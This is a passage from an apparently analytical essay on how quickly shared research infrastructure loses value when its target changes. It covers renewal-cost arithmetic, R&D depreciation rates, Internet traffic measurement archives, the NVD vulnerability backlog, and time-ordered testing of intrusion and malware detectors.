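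At s = 0.5 the limit is about 0.95B, so renewal is worthwhile even if it costs nearly as much each year as the infrastructure yields. At s = 0.9 the limit is about 0.70B, because renewal has less lost usefulness to restore. Renewal can therefore recover much of the value lost when a target changes quickly. With s = 0.5 and c = 0.5B, it raises the total from 1.9B to 10.8B, more than half the total for a stationary target.

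These limits assume an unlimited number of generations. Over five generations, the values fall to 0.76B and 0.22B because later renewals benefit few generations. The drop is much bigger at s = 0.9, where most of a renewal's value comes from carry-over.

The formula also compares only two policies, renewing every year and never renewing. If catching up after three years costs no more than catching up after one, waiting may be better than either. At s = 0.9 and c = 0.5B, yearly renewal gives 10.8B, but renewal every third year gives 15.5B. Yearly renewal is the best schedule only if c is below B(1 − s), the value lost by going one year without renewal. The assumption that delay doesn't raise the cost of catching up may suit infrastructure like the reference genome, whose curators issued major versions four years apart. It suits a database less well if staff have to work through every new item,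 because the items they skip this year add to next year's work.

The calculation treats B, s and c as constant and assumes that each renewal restores the infrastructure completely. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and a rising c can change the answer. Suppose s is 0.5 and the first renewal costs 0.3B, but the volume of new material raises the cost by 20% a year while B stays the same. The eighth yearly renewal would cost 1.07B, more than it could return. The US government's database of software vulnerabilities has had a growing workload of this sort. If the extra material also makes the infrastructure more useful, B rises as well, and the funder should watch the ratio of c to B.

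University supercomputers show what can happen when keeping up gets expensive. Snapp-Childs and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the number of American higher-education institutions on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers grew from 49 in 1993 to 100 in 2009. By November 2024, the list included only 15 systems that such institutions had paid for and owned, and the machine in last place had cost about $5 million. Universities can still do useful research on slower machines. Partial renewal is also often possible, but the formula doesn't include it.

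Assuming a constant s can mislead even more. Suppose researchers find that half of a project's usefulness survived the latest change of model. If every part of the project loses half its usefulness each year, the total is 1.9B. If instead half the project consists of invariants, which stay useful indefinitely, and the rest becomes worthless after a year, the total is 10.8B without any renewal, even though the measured carry-over after one generation is the same. A single comparison between an old AI model and its successor is therefore a poor guide to long-run value. Researchers need to test the same findings and tools over several generations to see whether the same parts keep surviving.

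### How fast companies' research loses value

Economists have estimated something like s for decades because statistical agencies need it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates the country's GDP, has treated research and development as an investment since 2013, much like buildings and machines. To value the accumulated stock, it needs a depreciation rate, the percentage of value that old research loses each year. A 15% rate corresponds to s = 0.85 with yearly generations.

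The resale price of a used truck shows how much value it has lost. Companies seldom sell used research, so its depreciation rate has to be inferred from indirect evidence or assumed. *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (Moylan and Okubo, 2020) recounts the Bureau of Economic Analysis's attempts to set one. Its experimental accounts in 1994 and 2002 used 11%, roughly the middle of the estimates available at the time. In 2006 it tried a flat 15%, and also a rate that climbed from about 16% in 1959 to 23% in 2002. The Bureau borrowed the rising rates from physical equipment and software, and for the years after 1987 from information-processing equipment in particular, so they don't show that research was losing value faster.

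Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, instead inferred the rates from companies' behaviour, using US government data for 1987 to 2007. Their method assumes that a company keeps spending on research until the last dollar just pays for itself in expected future profit. Economists can then use the company's sales and research spending to work out how quickly it expects that profit to fade. The rates were generally above 15% and varied by industry. The Bureau adopted this approach for the official accounts. Its rates include 10% a year for drug companies' research, 25% for semiconductor makers' and 40% for computer makers'. With no end date, the formula would give totals of about 7B, 3.5B and 2.3B at those rates.

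Other evidence points to much slower decay. *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (De Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2018) put depreciation at only 2–7% a year, using a survey that asked directly about revenue from inventions associated with Australian patents. A working-paper version, *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate*, gave 1–5%, with 8–9% in the first two years, and found that patent protection slowed the erosion of profits by one or two percentage points. Observing revenue directly is an advantage, but inventions that someone thought worth patenting may keep their value longer than a company's research as a whole. The gap between 2% and 40% is too wide to justify applying any one figure from this literature to alignment infrastructure.

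All these rates also measure private depreciation, the owner's loss of profit or revenue. Moylan and Okubo list its causes as including newer innovations, leaks of technical knowledge to competitors, and the expiry of patents. Competition matters so much that Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, describes the private rate as inherently variable, although most earlier studies assumed a constant rate, usually 15%. When a rival copies an invention, the inventor loses income, but customers can still use the invention, perhaps at a lower price. Shared infrastructure is meant to be copied, and it can stay useful long after an owner would have lost exclusive control of it. A company that released its data as quickly as the Human Genome Project did would have lost that control over each stretch of sequence within a day, but biologists were still using the project's sequence twenty years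 later.

Private depreciation therefore probably overstates how fast research loses its scientific usefulness. It could also understate that rate, since a patent can protect the income from a product long after researchers have lost interest in the technology. The Bureau expected government and nonprofit research to become obsolete more slowly than business research, reasoning that it is closer to basic science. That seems reasonable, but the Bureau did not measure it.

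The industry figures are better evidence against the strict form of premise 1, that infrastructure can pay off only over many years. American businesses spent about $396 billion on research and development in 2017, including in industries where the results lose a quarter or more of their private value every year. Moylan and Okubo report that past studies put the average private return on research at 20 to 30%, and that companies need higher returns when obsolescence is faster. Fast decay evidently raises the return that research must earn, but doesn't make research pointless. However, a company can choose projects with quick profits and charge for the results. A funder of a free public dataset can't do either as easily, and has to judge from the dataset's users whether B is large enough.

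### Practice at rebuilding, and records of change

The renewal cost c may not stay constant, because a team that rebuilds a test or a set of software tools every year may find ways to automate the work. Early renewals are then partly an investment in making later ones cheaper. If each renewal costs 20% less than the one before, at s = 0.5 over five generations, the first can cost up to 1.01B and the programme will still break even, compared with 0.76B if the cost never falls.

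Keeping such a team also gives the funder an option that the formula leaves out. After each generation, the funder can look at the new AI models and decide whether another renewal is worthwhile. If developers have switched to a kind of system on which the old tools don't work, the funder can stop paying or ask the team, which already knows how to build such tools, to make new ones. A funder who spent everything on one large project at the start has neither choice.

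The formula fits archives of change badly. In the formula, old material becomes less useful as the target changes, but the Harvard photographic plates and long river-gauge records became more useful because their targets changed. Suppose, generously, that a record's yearly value grows in proportion to its length, from B in the first year to 2B in the second and so on. Over five years it is worth about 13B before the cost of continuing it, nearly three times as much as ordinary infrastructure for a stationary target. A short horizon greatly reduces the record's total value because the most valuable years come last.

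Renewal also works differently for these archives. The staff of a test suite can skip a year and catch up later, but hydrologists cannot measure a flood they missed. Researchers who track how AI models change can have the same kind of gap if a developer withdraws a model before anyone has measured it or saved a copy.

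## Internet measurement, where traffic and uses kept changing

Paxson and Floyd (1997) called one section of *Why We Don't Know How to Simulate the Internet* "An Immense Moving Target". Engineers can't first test a new way of sending data on the whole Internet, so they test it in a simulation, which needs realistic assumptions about the network and its traffic. Paxson and Floyd warned that the measurements behind these assumptions could be out of date within months.

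Some of the change was plain growth. The Internet had 9 million computers in January 1996 and 16 million a year later, and traffic had been growing by about 80% a year since 1984. Someone who knows the growth rate can correct for it, much as astronomers correct for the motion of a star. Other changes had no such pattern. The median file transfer at the Berkeley laboratory was 4,500 bytes in October 1992, in a sample of 60,000, and 2,100 bytes five months later, in a sample of 80,000. A few extreme transfers can't move a median much, and chance is an unlikely explanation with samples that large. *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet* (Floyd and Paxson, 2001), a revised version of the paper, gives later medians for the same laboratory: 10,900 bytes in March 1998, 5,600 nine months later, 10,900 again after another year, then 62,000, then 10,000.

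People also began using the Internet for different things. The Web made up almost none of the laboratory's traffic until late 1992, but Web traffic then doubled every six weeks for two years. (The 2001 version says every seven or eight weeks. Over two years, traffic would grow about 165,000-fold at the first rate and 8,000- to 30,000-fold at the second, but either would have made a forecast from 1992 badly wrong.) The MBone, a system for broadcasting audio and video, did not exist in January 1992. Three years later it made up 20% of the data at one research laboratory, 40% at another and over half at a third, but the Web soon overshadowed it. The dominant applications replaced one another within a few years, while the network as a whole changed gradually.

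Floyd and Paxson draw the same contrast as the critic. They write that a physicist who simulates particles can presume that the underlying reality won't change radically during the research, but an Internet researcher can't. Even so, Floyd helped to build NS, a free simulator to which many researchers contributed code, and the 2001 paper recommends sharing simulators and simulation scripts so that others can check the results. It also warns that if everyone uses the same simulator, its bugs will affect everyone's work.

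### The search for invariants

Data crosses the Internet in small pieces called packets. Machines called routers pass each packet from link to link towards its destination. When packets arrive faster than a router can forward them, it holds some in a memory called a buffer, or drops them. An engineer choosing a buffer's size therefore needs to know how unevenly packets arrive.

Paxson and Floyd's first remedy was to search for invariants that measurements had confirmed in a very wide range of settings. They did not trust invariants that rested on theory alone, because measurements had so often overturned them.

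Their first candidate was that traffic is self-similar, meaning it looks about equally bursty whether someone counts packets per second or per minute. Traditional network models predicted that busy and quiet moments would cancel out, so that traffic per minute would look smooth. In the measurements, bursts persisted at every timescale from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of minutes. A larger buffer helps less with such traffic, because a busy spell can last long enough to fill it.

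The traditional models did work for user sessions. A session starts when a person decides to log in somewhere or fetch a file. These starts follow a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at some average rate, so an unusually busy minute doesn't help predict the next one. The model has to let the rate vary from hour to hour, because people use the network less when they sleep or eat lunch. The separate connections within a session don't fit the Poisson pattern, probably because one user action often sets off several.

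The sizes of files, Web items and bursts of traffic have heavy tails, meaning that enormous values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Paxson and Floyd describe these tails with the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a value exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

for any x above a minimum m. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so the variance of a sample tends to keep growing as the sample gets larger and never settles. With α = 1.2, about one in sixteen of the files above any given size is more than ten times that size.

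These invariants describe the shape of a distribution but not its parameters, so the median file transfer could halve in five months without the shape changing. For all but the extreme connection sizes, Paxson and Floyd's rule of thumb was a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Researchers still had to measure the mean and variance for each site, and even then the fit was sometimes poor. But when the shape does hold, updating an old description takes only two new numbers.

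An invariant can also stay true but stop being useful. The list also included the timing of packets from a person typing on a remote computer, which two separate studies had found to follow the same distribution. That may well still hold, but typing now makes up a negligible part of Internet traffic. The safest invariant in the 2001 version comes from physics. A signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to travel the 5,850 kilometres from New York to Paris.

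When researchers had no invariant to rely on, Paxson and Floyd advised them to repeat a simulation over a wide range of conditions, often spanning several orders of magnitude, and to change one factor at a time. Floyd and Kohler (2002), in *Internet Research Needs Better Models*, show how testing only one set of conditions can mislead. They simulated a router handling long transfers that all had the same round-trip time, 240 milliseconds, and the queue in its buffer swung between full and nearly empty. With round-trip times from 20 to 460 milliseconds and mostly Web traffic, which is closer to measured conditions, the swings were much milder. An engineer who had run only the first simulation might have spent years trying to fix a problem that real routers hardly have.

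Paxson and Floyd point out a weakness in this second remedy. A factor that makes no difference when changed might still make one when the other factors have different values. The remedy also requires measurements to establish which ranges are realistic. Floyd and Kohler complained that experimental studies had not confirmed the models in use, and asked for a shared repository of models and scenarios.

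### Replaying a recording and modelling its source

A researcher might hope to avoid all these assumptions by recording real traffic (a packet trace) and playing it back in the simulation. With enough traces from enough places, the simulation would seem to include everything that happens on a real network.

Most senders on the Internet adjust to congestion. They slow down when they detect missing packets and speed up again when the congestion passes. The packet times in a trace therefore depend on how busy the network was that day, including at points far from where the trace was recorded. Suppose a bottleneck held a sender to one megabit a second. If a researcher replays the trace over a simulated network without the bottleneck, the packets still arrive at one megabit a second, though a real sender would have sped up. If the simulated network is overloaded, the replayed packets keep coming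 when a real sender would have slowed down. Floyd and Paxson call this problem insidious because the results look plausible and contain no sign of the mistake.

Lucas found the same mistake in economic models. A recorded conversation with an AI model has a similar limitation, because the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier replies.

Researchers can reuse a description of the traffic source. Network conditions usually have little effect on which pages a person asks for, how large they are or how long the person reads before asking for another. A researcher can extract those facts from the trace and have simulated senders transmit the same pages, while the simulated network determines when each packet goes out. This doesn't always work, because people give up on a connection that is too slow and some video services lower their picture quality when the network is busy. For those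 sources, the researcher also has to work out how they adapt.

The carry-over share therefore depends on what people extract from a record as well as on how fast the target changes. A trace may be nearly useless for packet-level analysis and still be good evidence of what users were doing.

### Fourteen years of traffic from one Japanese network

By 2009 some researchers were arguing that self-similarity would disappear. Links were getting faster and each carried the traffic of more people, so they expected the bursts to average out and leave traffic that looked Poisson. Fontugne, Abry and colleagues (2017), in *Scaling in Internet Traffic*, tested this on the MAWI archive, which contains a fifteen-minute trace for each day since 2001. The traces come from WIDE, a network that connects Japanese universities and research institutes to the rest of the Internet. Fontugne and colleagues used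 the 1,176 traces from the first seven days of every month from 2001 to 2014.

They estimated the Hurst parameter, H, which measures how slowly bursts average out. Averaging traffic over periods m times as long multiplies the typical size of the fluctuations by m^(H−1). For Poisson traffic, H is 0.5, so going from one-second to 100-second averages cuts the fluctuations to 10% of their original size. As H approaches 1, averaging makes hardly any difference.

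On the WIDE network, H rose from about 0.86 to about 0.94 in mid-2006, when the operators replaced a 100-megabit link with a gigabit one. At those values, 100-second averages keep 52% of the fluctuation before the change and 76% after it. The prediction that bursts would fade as links grew was wrong for this network, where they became more persistent, if anything.

The overall scaling pattern also persisted. In more than 99% of the traces, traffic followed one statistical rule over periods longer than about half a second and a different one over shorter periods. The boundary moved only from about half a second in 2001 to a quarter of a second in 2014, even though the mix of applications changed and computer worms repeatedly flooded the network during those years.

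Fontugne and colleagues describe this as remarkable constancy. That description fits the pattern, but an engineer who relied on the 2005 value of H in 2007 would have underestimated how long busy periods last. Both the link and the point where WIDE recorded its traffic changed in 2006, so the change in H could partly reflect the new vantage point. Astronomers had the same trouble with the Harvard plates. The WIDE recordings also cover only 15 minutes each afternoon on one academic network, so they can't represent the whole Internet.

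The result needed newer statistics as well as a long archive. When Fontugne and colleagues estimated H from each whole trace, it varied from day to day by far more than sampling error could explain, and anyone relying on those estimates would have concluded that there was no invariant. The variation came from abnormal traffic such as attacks, scans and worms, which was present almost every day. One worm, Sasser, accounted for 68% of all packets at its peak. So they divided each trace into sixteen parts by sender address, analysed each part separately and took the median. A flood from a single sender falls into one part and barely affects the median. The method fails when abnormal traffic outweighs everything else, as it did at the height of Sasser.

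Researchers published this way of dividing traffic after the archive began. If WIDE had thrown away the traces and kept only daily estimates of H, nobody could have corrected the estimates later.

Sometimes the abnormal traffic came from other researchers' experiments. Fontugne and colleagues also studied a continuous three-day recording from June 2013, in which the cruder estimates appeared to follow a daily cycle. Much of the cycle came from Trinocular, an experiment that detects outages by sending test packets to millions of blocks of addresses. It was running mainly at night in Japan.

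The three-day recording also allowed a test of the mechanism. Mathematicians had shown in the 1990s that heavy-tailed transfer sizes should produce persistent bursts, because a few huge transfers keep a link busy for a long time. The theory predicts H = (3 − α)/2, where α describes the tail of the sizes. Fontugne and colleagues measured α as 1.19, which predicts an H of 0.905, and separately measured H as 0.90. This agreement makes the invariant more believable than fourteen years of similar values would on their own. It also answers Gergen's complaint about testability, because the theory would be wrong if transfers became much more equal in size and the bursts persisted anyway.

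Traffic at shorter timescales remains less clear. For years researchers disagreed about whether it is multifractal, which roughly means that its burstiness itself varies in a complicated way. Abry and co-authors argued in a 2005 paper that it is not. The 2017 study finds evidence that it is, and attributes the earlier result to weaker methods.

### The standing platforms and who pays for them

The RIPE NCC, which distributes Internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, has run a measurement network called RIPE Atlas since 2010. Volunteers connect small devices called probes to their networks, and registered users can have the probes test whether a distant computer responds, how long it takes and what route the packets follow. According to RIPE NCC's *Annual Report 2025*, Atlas had about 14,400 connected probes that year in 184 countries, and 963 anchors, which are more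 powerful devices. Together they returned about 18,300 results a second. About 16,500 of Atlas's 83,300 users were active.

RIPE NCC's *Activity Plan and Budget 2026* (2025) puts the cost of Atlas at €1.55 million for 2025 and €1.7 million for 2026. Most of the money comes from fees paid by RIPE NCC's members, who are largely network operators. The 2025 budget is about €94 per active user, excluding the electricity and connections that volunteers provide and the computing support that Atlas shares with other services.

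*Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (Nosyk, Tashiro and colleagues, 2025) examined everything the platform did on 21 February 2024. Of its routine measurements, 240 had been running since 2010, and 96 of the probes connected that day had first joined in 2010. But owners had abandoned more than 20,000 of the 36,900 registered devices, so Atlas has to keep recruiting new hosts to maintain the network. Coverage is also uneven. Germany and the United States together had 28% of the active devices, and 32 countries had one each.

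More than a thousand scientific publications have used Atlas. Nosyk and colleagues examined 79 from 2019 to 2023 and found that more than half used measurements the researchers had ordered themselves. So a good part of Atlas's value comes from giving researchers a working instrument now, as a shared computing service does. The routine measurements are also useful for many kinds of questions. Using only the lookups that every probe makes by default, Nosyk and colleagues found that most probes in China and Iran received false addresses for Facebook and Instagram, a common method of censorship.

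The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. RouteViews, at the University of Oregon, collects these routing announcements and makes them available for free. It started in 1995 with a single collector, and according to CAIDA its archive goes back to 1997. *The RouteViews Project* (Paeps, 2026) reports that it now has more than 40 collectors and that grants from the US National Science Foundation and donations support it. Between 2013 and 2017 the foundation gave the University of Oregon $797,255 to expand the collection of routing data, very probably for RouteViews.

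CAIDA, the Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis in San Diego, collects its own data and processes RouteViews data to make it easier to use. Its most popular public dataset, built from RouteViews data, maps each block of addresses to the network it belongs to. More than 56,000 users downloaded that dataset in 2025, though some of them may be automated programs, since CAIDA says that use of some of its resources grew as much as a hundredfold in a year.

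How much old data people need depends on what they are doing. An operator tracing a fault needs to know what the network is doing now. Someone watching for hijacks, in which one network announces addresses that belong to another, also needs a recent record of who normally announces them. Studies of how the Internet's structure has evolved or how new security technology has spread need many years of data. APNIC's *All the new things* (2026) lists all four among the uses of RouteViews.

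Archives also get more expensive to keep as they grow. The RIPE NCC has budgeted €950,000 for its own routing archive in 2026. In 2025 it held the number of contributing networks steady to limit the growth of the data, and it plans to keep complete routing tables from only 400 to 500 of them in the long-term archive. Researchers will lose little if the discarded tables mostly repeat what the others contain, but otherwise the archive will lose some of the coverage that made it useful.

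The critic could reasonably reply that Internet traffic changed, but the protocols these platforms measure mostly didn't. BGP has been in its fourth version since the mid-1990s, and the basic tests that Atlas runs date from the 1980s. A RouteViews file from 1997 means much the same thing as one from last week because network operators have to share a protocol to stay connected to one another. AI developers are under no such pressure to keep the internals of their models alike.

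The platforms' monetary value is also hard to estimate. Users, downloads and papers are easy to count, but one download may save a company from an expensive mistake while another is never opened. Nosyk and colleagues cite an estimate that Facebook's worldwide outage in 2021, which lasted about six hours, cost the company $65 million. If the loss was proportional to time, shortening the outage by about eleven minutes would have saved enough to run Atlas for a year. Atlas's cost is therefore small compared with the loss from such an outage, but this isn't evidence that Atlas has ever shortened one by that much.

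### Regularities that failed and records that aged

In 1999 Michalis, Petros and Christos Faloutsos reported that the number of connections per router follows a power law, so that most routers have a few connections and a small number have very many. Two years later, Floyd and Paxson mentioned this as a possible invariant that researchers were still investigating. Other scientists went further and described an Internet held together by a few giant hubs, so that attackers could bring down the Internet by removing those hubs.

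Much of the evidence came from traceroute, a tool that lists the routers along the path to a destination. In 2003 Anukool Lakhina and colleagues simulated networks with no power law and mapped them by tracing paths from a few starting points. Near those points the paths passed through most of each router's connections, but farther away they usually revealed only one or two. The resulting maps showed a few routers with many connections and many routers with few, much like a power law. In 2009 Walter Willinger, David Alderson and John Doyle argued that the original router map could never have supported the claim. Traceroute doesn't detect some of the switching equipment between routers, so routers that share such equipment can appear to be directly connected. Connections between whole networks are certainly distributed very unevenly, whatever the exact curve. But the case for giant router hubs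 rested largely on maps whose users had mistaken a flaw in the tool for a property of the Internet. More maps made the same way would have increased their confidence without correcting the error.

Some work was out of date before anyone could use it. In the 1990s most computers sent data using a version of the Transmission Control Protocol called Reno, which performed badly when several packets went missing at once. Researchers designed router features to compensate. Floyd and Paxson write that by the time manufacturers could have built those features into routers, computers would have moved on to newer versions that handled such losses better. The measurements of Reno were correct, but its weakness was a detail of the software that developers were able to fix.

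Encryption has made other measurements harder. Observers can no longer read most Web traffic, although this matters less for archives like MAWI, which removes packet contents before publication. The loss of round-trip times may be more serious for researchers. Fontugne and colleagues estimated them by matching packets with the acknowledgements that came back. This method doesn't work on QUIC, a newer protocol that many large websites use, because QUIC encrypts its acknowledgements. Researchers can still estimate H from the size and arrival time of each packet, which remain visible.

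Fontugne and colleagues could name only four collections of traces large enough for studies over many years. CAIDA's *Integrated Library for Advancing Network Data Science* attributes the general shortage of good Internet data to the cost of equipment and storage, privacy and commercial secrecy, and weak incentives to share. CAIDA's own traces from 10-gigabit backbone links ran from 2008 to January 2019 and ended when the monitored link moved to 100 gigabits, which CAIDA's equipment could not record.

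Yet CAIDA counts 350 publications between October 2021 and February 2025 that used the 10-gigabit traces, more than the 320 that used its routing data. Even the newest trace was more than two and a half years old when the first of these papers came out. Some researchers presumably wanted realistic traffic to test a program on and did not care about its date. Others may have used old traces because they could not get new ones.

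## Software security, where the target changes in response to study

Computer attackers are a reactive target because they respond to what defenders learn, whereas internet users changed their habits regardless of what researchers were measuring. When antivirus companies learn to recognise a malicious program, its writers alter it, and when a software company repairs one flaw, attackers look for another. Developers also keep rewriting software for reasons unrelated to attacks, and each new version can remove old flaws or introduce new ones.

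Governments, companies and researchers have built a lot of shared security infrastructure anyway. How long it stays useful depends on what it stores. A register lists known flaws, a dataset holds examples of attacks or malicious programs, and a testing service holds a procedure for finding flaws nobody knows about yet.

### Registers of known flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something they shouldn't, such as read other people's files. In the 1990s each security company had its own names for vulnerabilities, so someone who ran two companies' scanning programs could not easily tell whether the programs had found one problem or two. In 1999 MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a unique number and a short description. The list had 321 entries in its first year and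 now has more than 300,000, according to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026).

A CVE entry's number and description aren't enough to decide what to repair first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore runs the National Vulnerability Database, which copies each entry within about an hour. NIST analysts then "enrich" the entry by adding a severity score and a list of the affected product versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). A hospital's scanning program can use that list to check the hospital's computers for affected software. Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026) lists software vendors, insurers, IT managers, academic researchers and government agencies among the database's users.

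An old entry stays useful for as long as someone runs the affected software, which can be a long time. A CVE number from 1999 still refers to the same flaw, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws attackers have exploited that includes a Windows flaw from 2002. The expensive part of running a register is dealing with new entries.

### Why NIST stopped analysing every entry

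CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. NIST (2026) said in April 2026 that it had enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. The CVE list grew by 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

NIST gave up trying to enrich every flaw in its vulnerability database. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists three kinds of flaw that still get priority: those in CISA's catalogue, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. The database still lists all the others, but NIST has not scheduled any analysis of them. It moved its whole backlog from before March 2026 into the same unscheduled category. Users can email NIST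 to request analysis of a particular entry.

Just Security reports that the database has 21 analysts, which works out to about 2,000 entries each in 2025, or eight every working day. Monthly disclosures then more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat analysts reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). At their 2025 pace, the 21 analysts would have needed three months to enrich the August entries alone, and keeping up with August's volume would take about 64 analysts.

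Hardly anyone had planned for so many CVE entries in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported two forecasts for the year, about 50,000 and 70,135. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by 13 November, though another tracker had 97,664 the next morning.

The work of keeping the database current grew faster than its staff. The critic could present this as shared infrastructure failing because its target kept changing, but the old entries were still useful and people still wanted new ones.

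Funding problems also contributed to the backlog, which began in early 2024 with what Just Security calls a funding disruption. At its worst, the disruption left three-quarters of new entries unprocessed. The CVE list itself faced a more serious threat in 2025, when MITRE's federal contract was about to expire. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. Members of the security community set up a CVE Foundation that could one day take over, and the European Union launched its own vulnerability database. Security teams around the world depended on the CVE list, but after 26 years it still had no secure source of funding.

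Just Security wants Congress to restore full enrichment, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars a year, with budgets that grow with the number of entries. Whether this is worth the money depends on the value of the extra entries. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of disclosed flaws, a share that has stayed steady as the total has grown. (Google's analysts count only about 18 newly exploited flaws a month, so the count depends heavily on the source.) Jerry Gamblin, who made the forecast of 70,135, told a forum in July that the list exists to name flaws and that its growth is no catastrophe. Several other speakers there made the similar point that disclosed flaws are multiplying much faster than exploited ones (CVE Program, 2026).

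Nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use, and the severity score and product list help people guess. Skipping new entries can therefore do harm even if almost all of them describe flaws that nobody will ever use. Just Security criticizes CISA's catalogue, which can't replace this information, for adding a flaw only after an attack. NIST's change is likely to hurt users who have no substitute, such as rural hospitals, which probably can't buy their own analysis as a large bank can.

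Most of the growth in 2026 came from people searching code with AI, according to Josh Bressers of VulnCheck. Some of their submissions were false. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of the 55 flaws that someone published from a single code repository, yet they still reached the US database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). This is closer to a real failure of the infrastructure than the backlog is, because each false entry wastes the time of everyone who checks it.

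True vulnerability reports can take as much work to handle as false ones. The maintainer of *curl*, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026 after a flood of fabricated reports. Good reports then began to arrive in large numbers. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each takes hours to days to assess, although the repair is usually quick once he has confirmed the problem. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting some reports to its open-source reward scheme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

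AI might eventually reduce the work of renewal as well. People at the July forum said AI helped them draft entries, reproduce flaws and match them to products, but most still had growing backlogs. In August NIST asked the public how it should automate the database.

### Intrusion data that researchers kept using

An intrusion detector watches a network for signs of attack. To compare detectors, researchers need traffic with the attacks labelled, but organisations rarely publish their own traffic. In 1998 the US military research agency DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to create a labelled dataset. The laboratory simulated the network of an Air Force base, with scripted users sending email and browsing the Web, and launched known attacks against it. It produced a second version in 1999. The KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used data from the 1998 version for its 1999 competition. The contest's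 training set had about 4.9 million connections, each with 41 measurements and a label marking it as normal or as part of a particular attack.

The contest's training data soon went out of date. About 57% of the records came from one attack, called smurf. The attacker sends a message to every machine on a network at once and gives the victim's address as the return address, so that all the machines reply to the victim. In August 1999 the Internet's standards body told router manufacturers to block such messages by default.

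Other faults had been there from the start. John McHugh complained in 2000 that Lincoln Laboratory had never shown that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found a serious accidental flaw in the 1999 data. Every packet carries a counter that routers reduce as they pass it on. The counter was 127 or 254 in most normal traffic, and the values 126 and 253 appeared only in attacks. A detector could therefore catch attacks by using a quirk of the laboratory's equipment, a method that would not work anywhere else.

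In 2009, Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the records in the KDD data were duplicates. They also trained 21 detectors, and all 21 correctly classified the same 86% of the test records, so only the other 14% could show which detector was better.

Researchers kept using the KDD data, and a later review by Atilla Özgür and Hamit Erdem found 149 journal articles from 2010 to 2015 that relied on it. It was free and convenient, and a new detector needed scores on it for comparison with older ones. Counting users would have made the dataset look like a great success, but by then it was probably leading some researchers towards detectors that would not work. A bad test can do more harm than good, which the simple model doesn't capture because its carry-over share can't fall below zero.

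### Malware detectors tested in time order

Researchers have measured how quickly examples of Android malware (malicious software) go out of date. A malware detector learns from apps already labelled as malicious or harmless. To test one, researchers commonly took a collection of apps covering several years, trained the detector on a random selection and tested it on the rest. Detectors scored up to 0.99 out of 1, which made the problem look almost solved.

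Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, objected that a random split lets a detector train on apps newer than the ones it is tested on. Malware comes in families of close relatives, so a training set with apps from every year will probably contain a relative of nearly every malicious app in the test set. A detector on someone's phone has no training examples from a family that appeared last week.

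Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study in *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They trained two detectors on the 2014 apps, then tested them on apps from each month of the next four years without retraining. One detector, Drebin, is a simple statistical model that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. The other, DeepDrebin, is a neural network that uses the same features.

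They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To summarise the monthly scores in one number, they defined the area under time, or AUT. If P(k) is the score in month k and there are N months,

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

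AUT is the average height of the line that joins a detector's monthly scores. If a detector scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in four months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.7, 0.55 and 0.5, and its AUT is the average of those three numbers, about 0.58. A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1.

With random splits, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When the data were split in time order, their AUTs over 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. Kan and colleagues found a loss of up to 50% across the settings they tried. An unrealistic share of malware can inflate the scores further. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test apps, Drebin scored 0.98 on a random split.

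| Year of test apps | Drebin (AUT) | DeepDrebin (AUT) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Drebin kept 71% of its first-year score in the second year. If its score had kept falling at that rate, it would have been about 0.26 in 2018. It was 0.39, which suggests that some of what Drebin learned in 2014 was more durable than the rest. I wouldn't put much weight on that difference, because the quarterly scores vary widely. Drebin averaged 0.55 in one quarter of 2018 and 0.14 in the next. For comparison, flagging every app as malware would have scored about 0.18.

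The detectors mostly failed by missing malware. Over the first two years, Drebin's precision averaged 0.85 but its recall only 0.49. What it had learned about 2014 malware was still largely true, and the apps it flagged were usually malicious, but it missed about half of the malware then in circulation.

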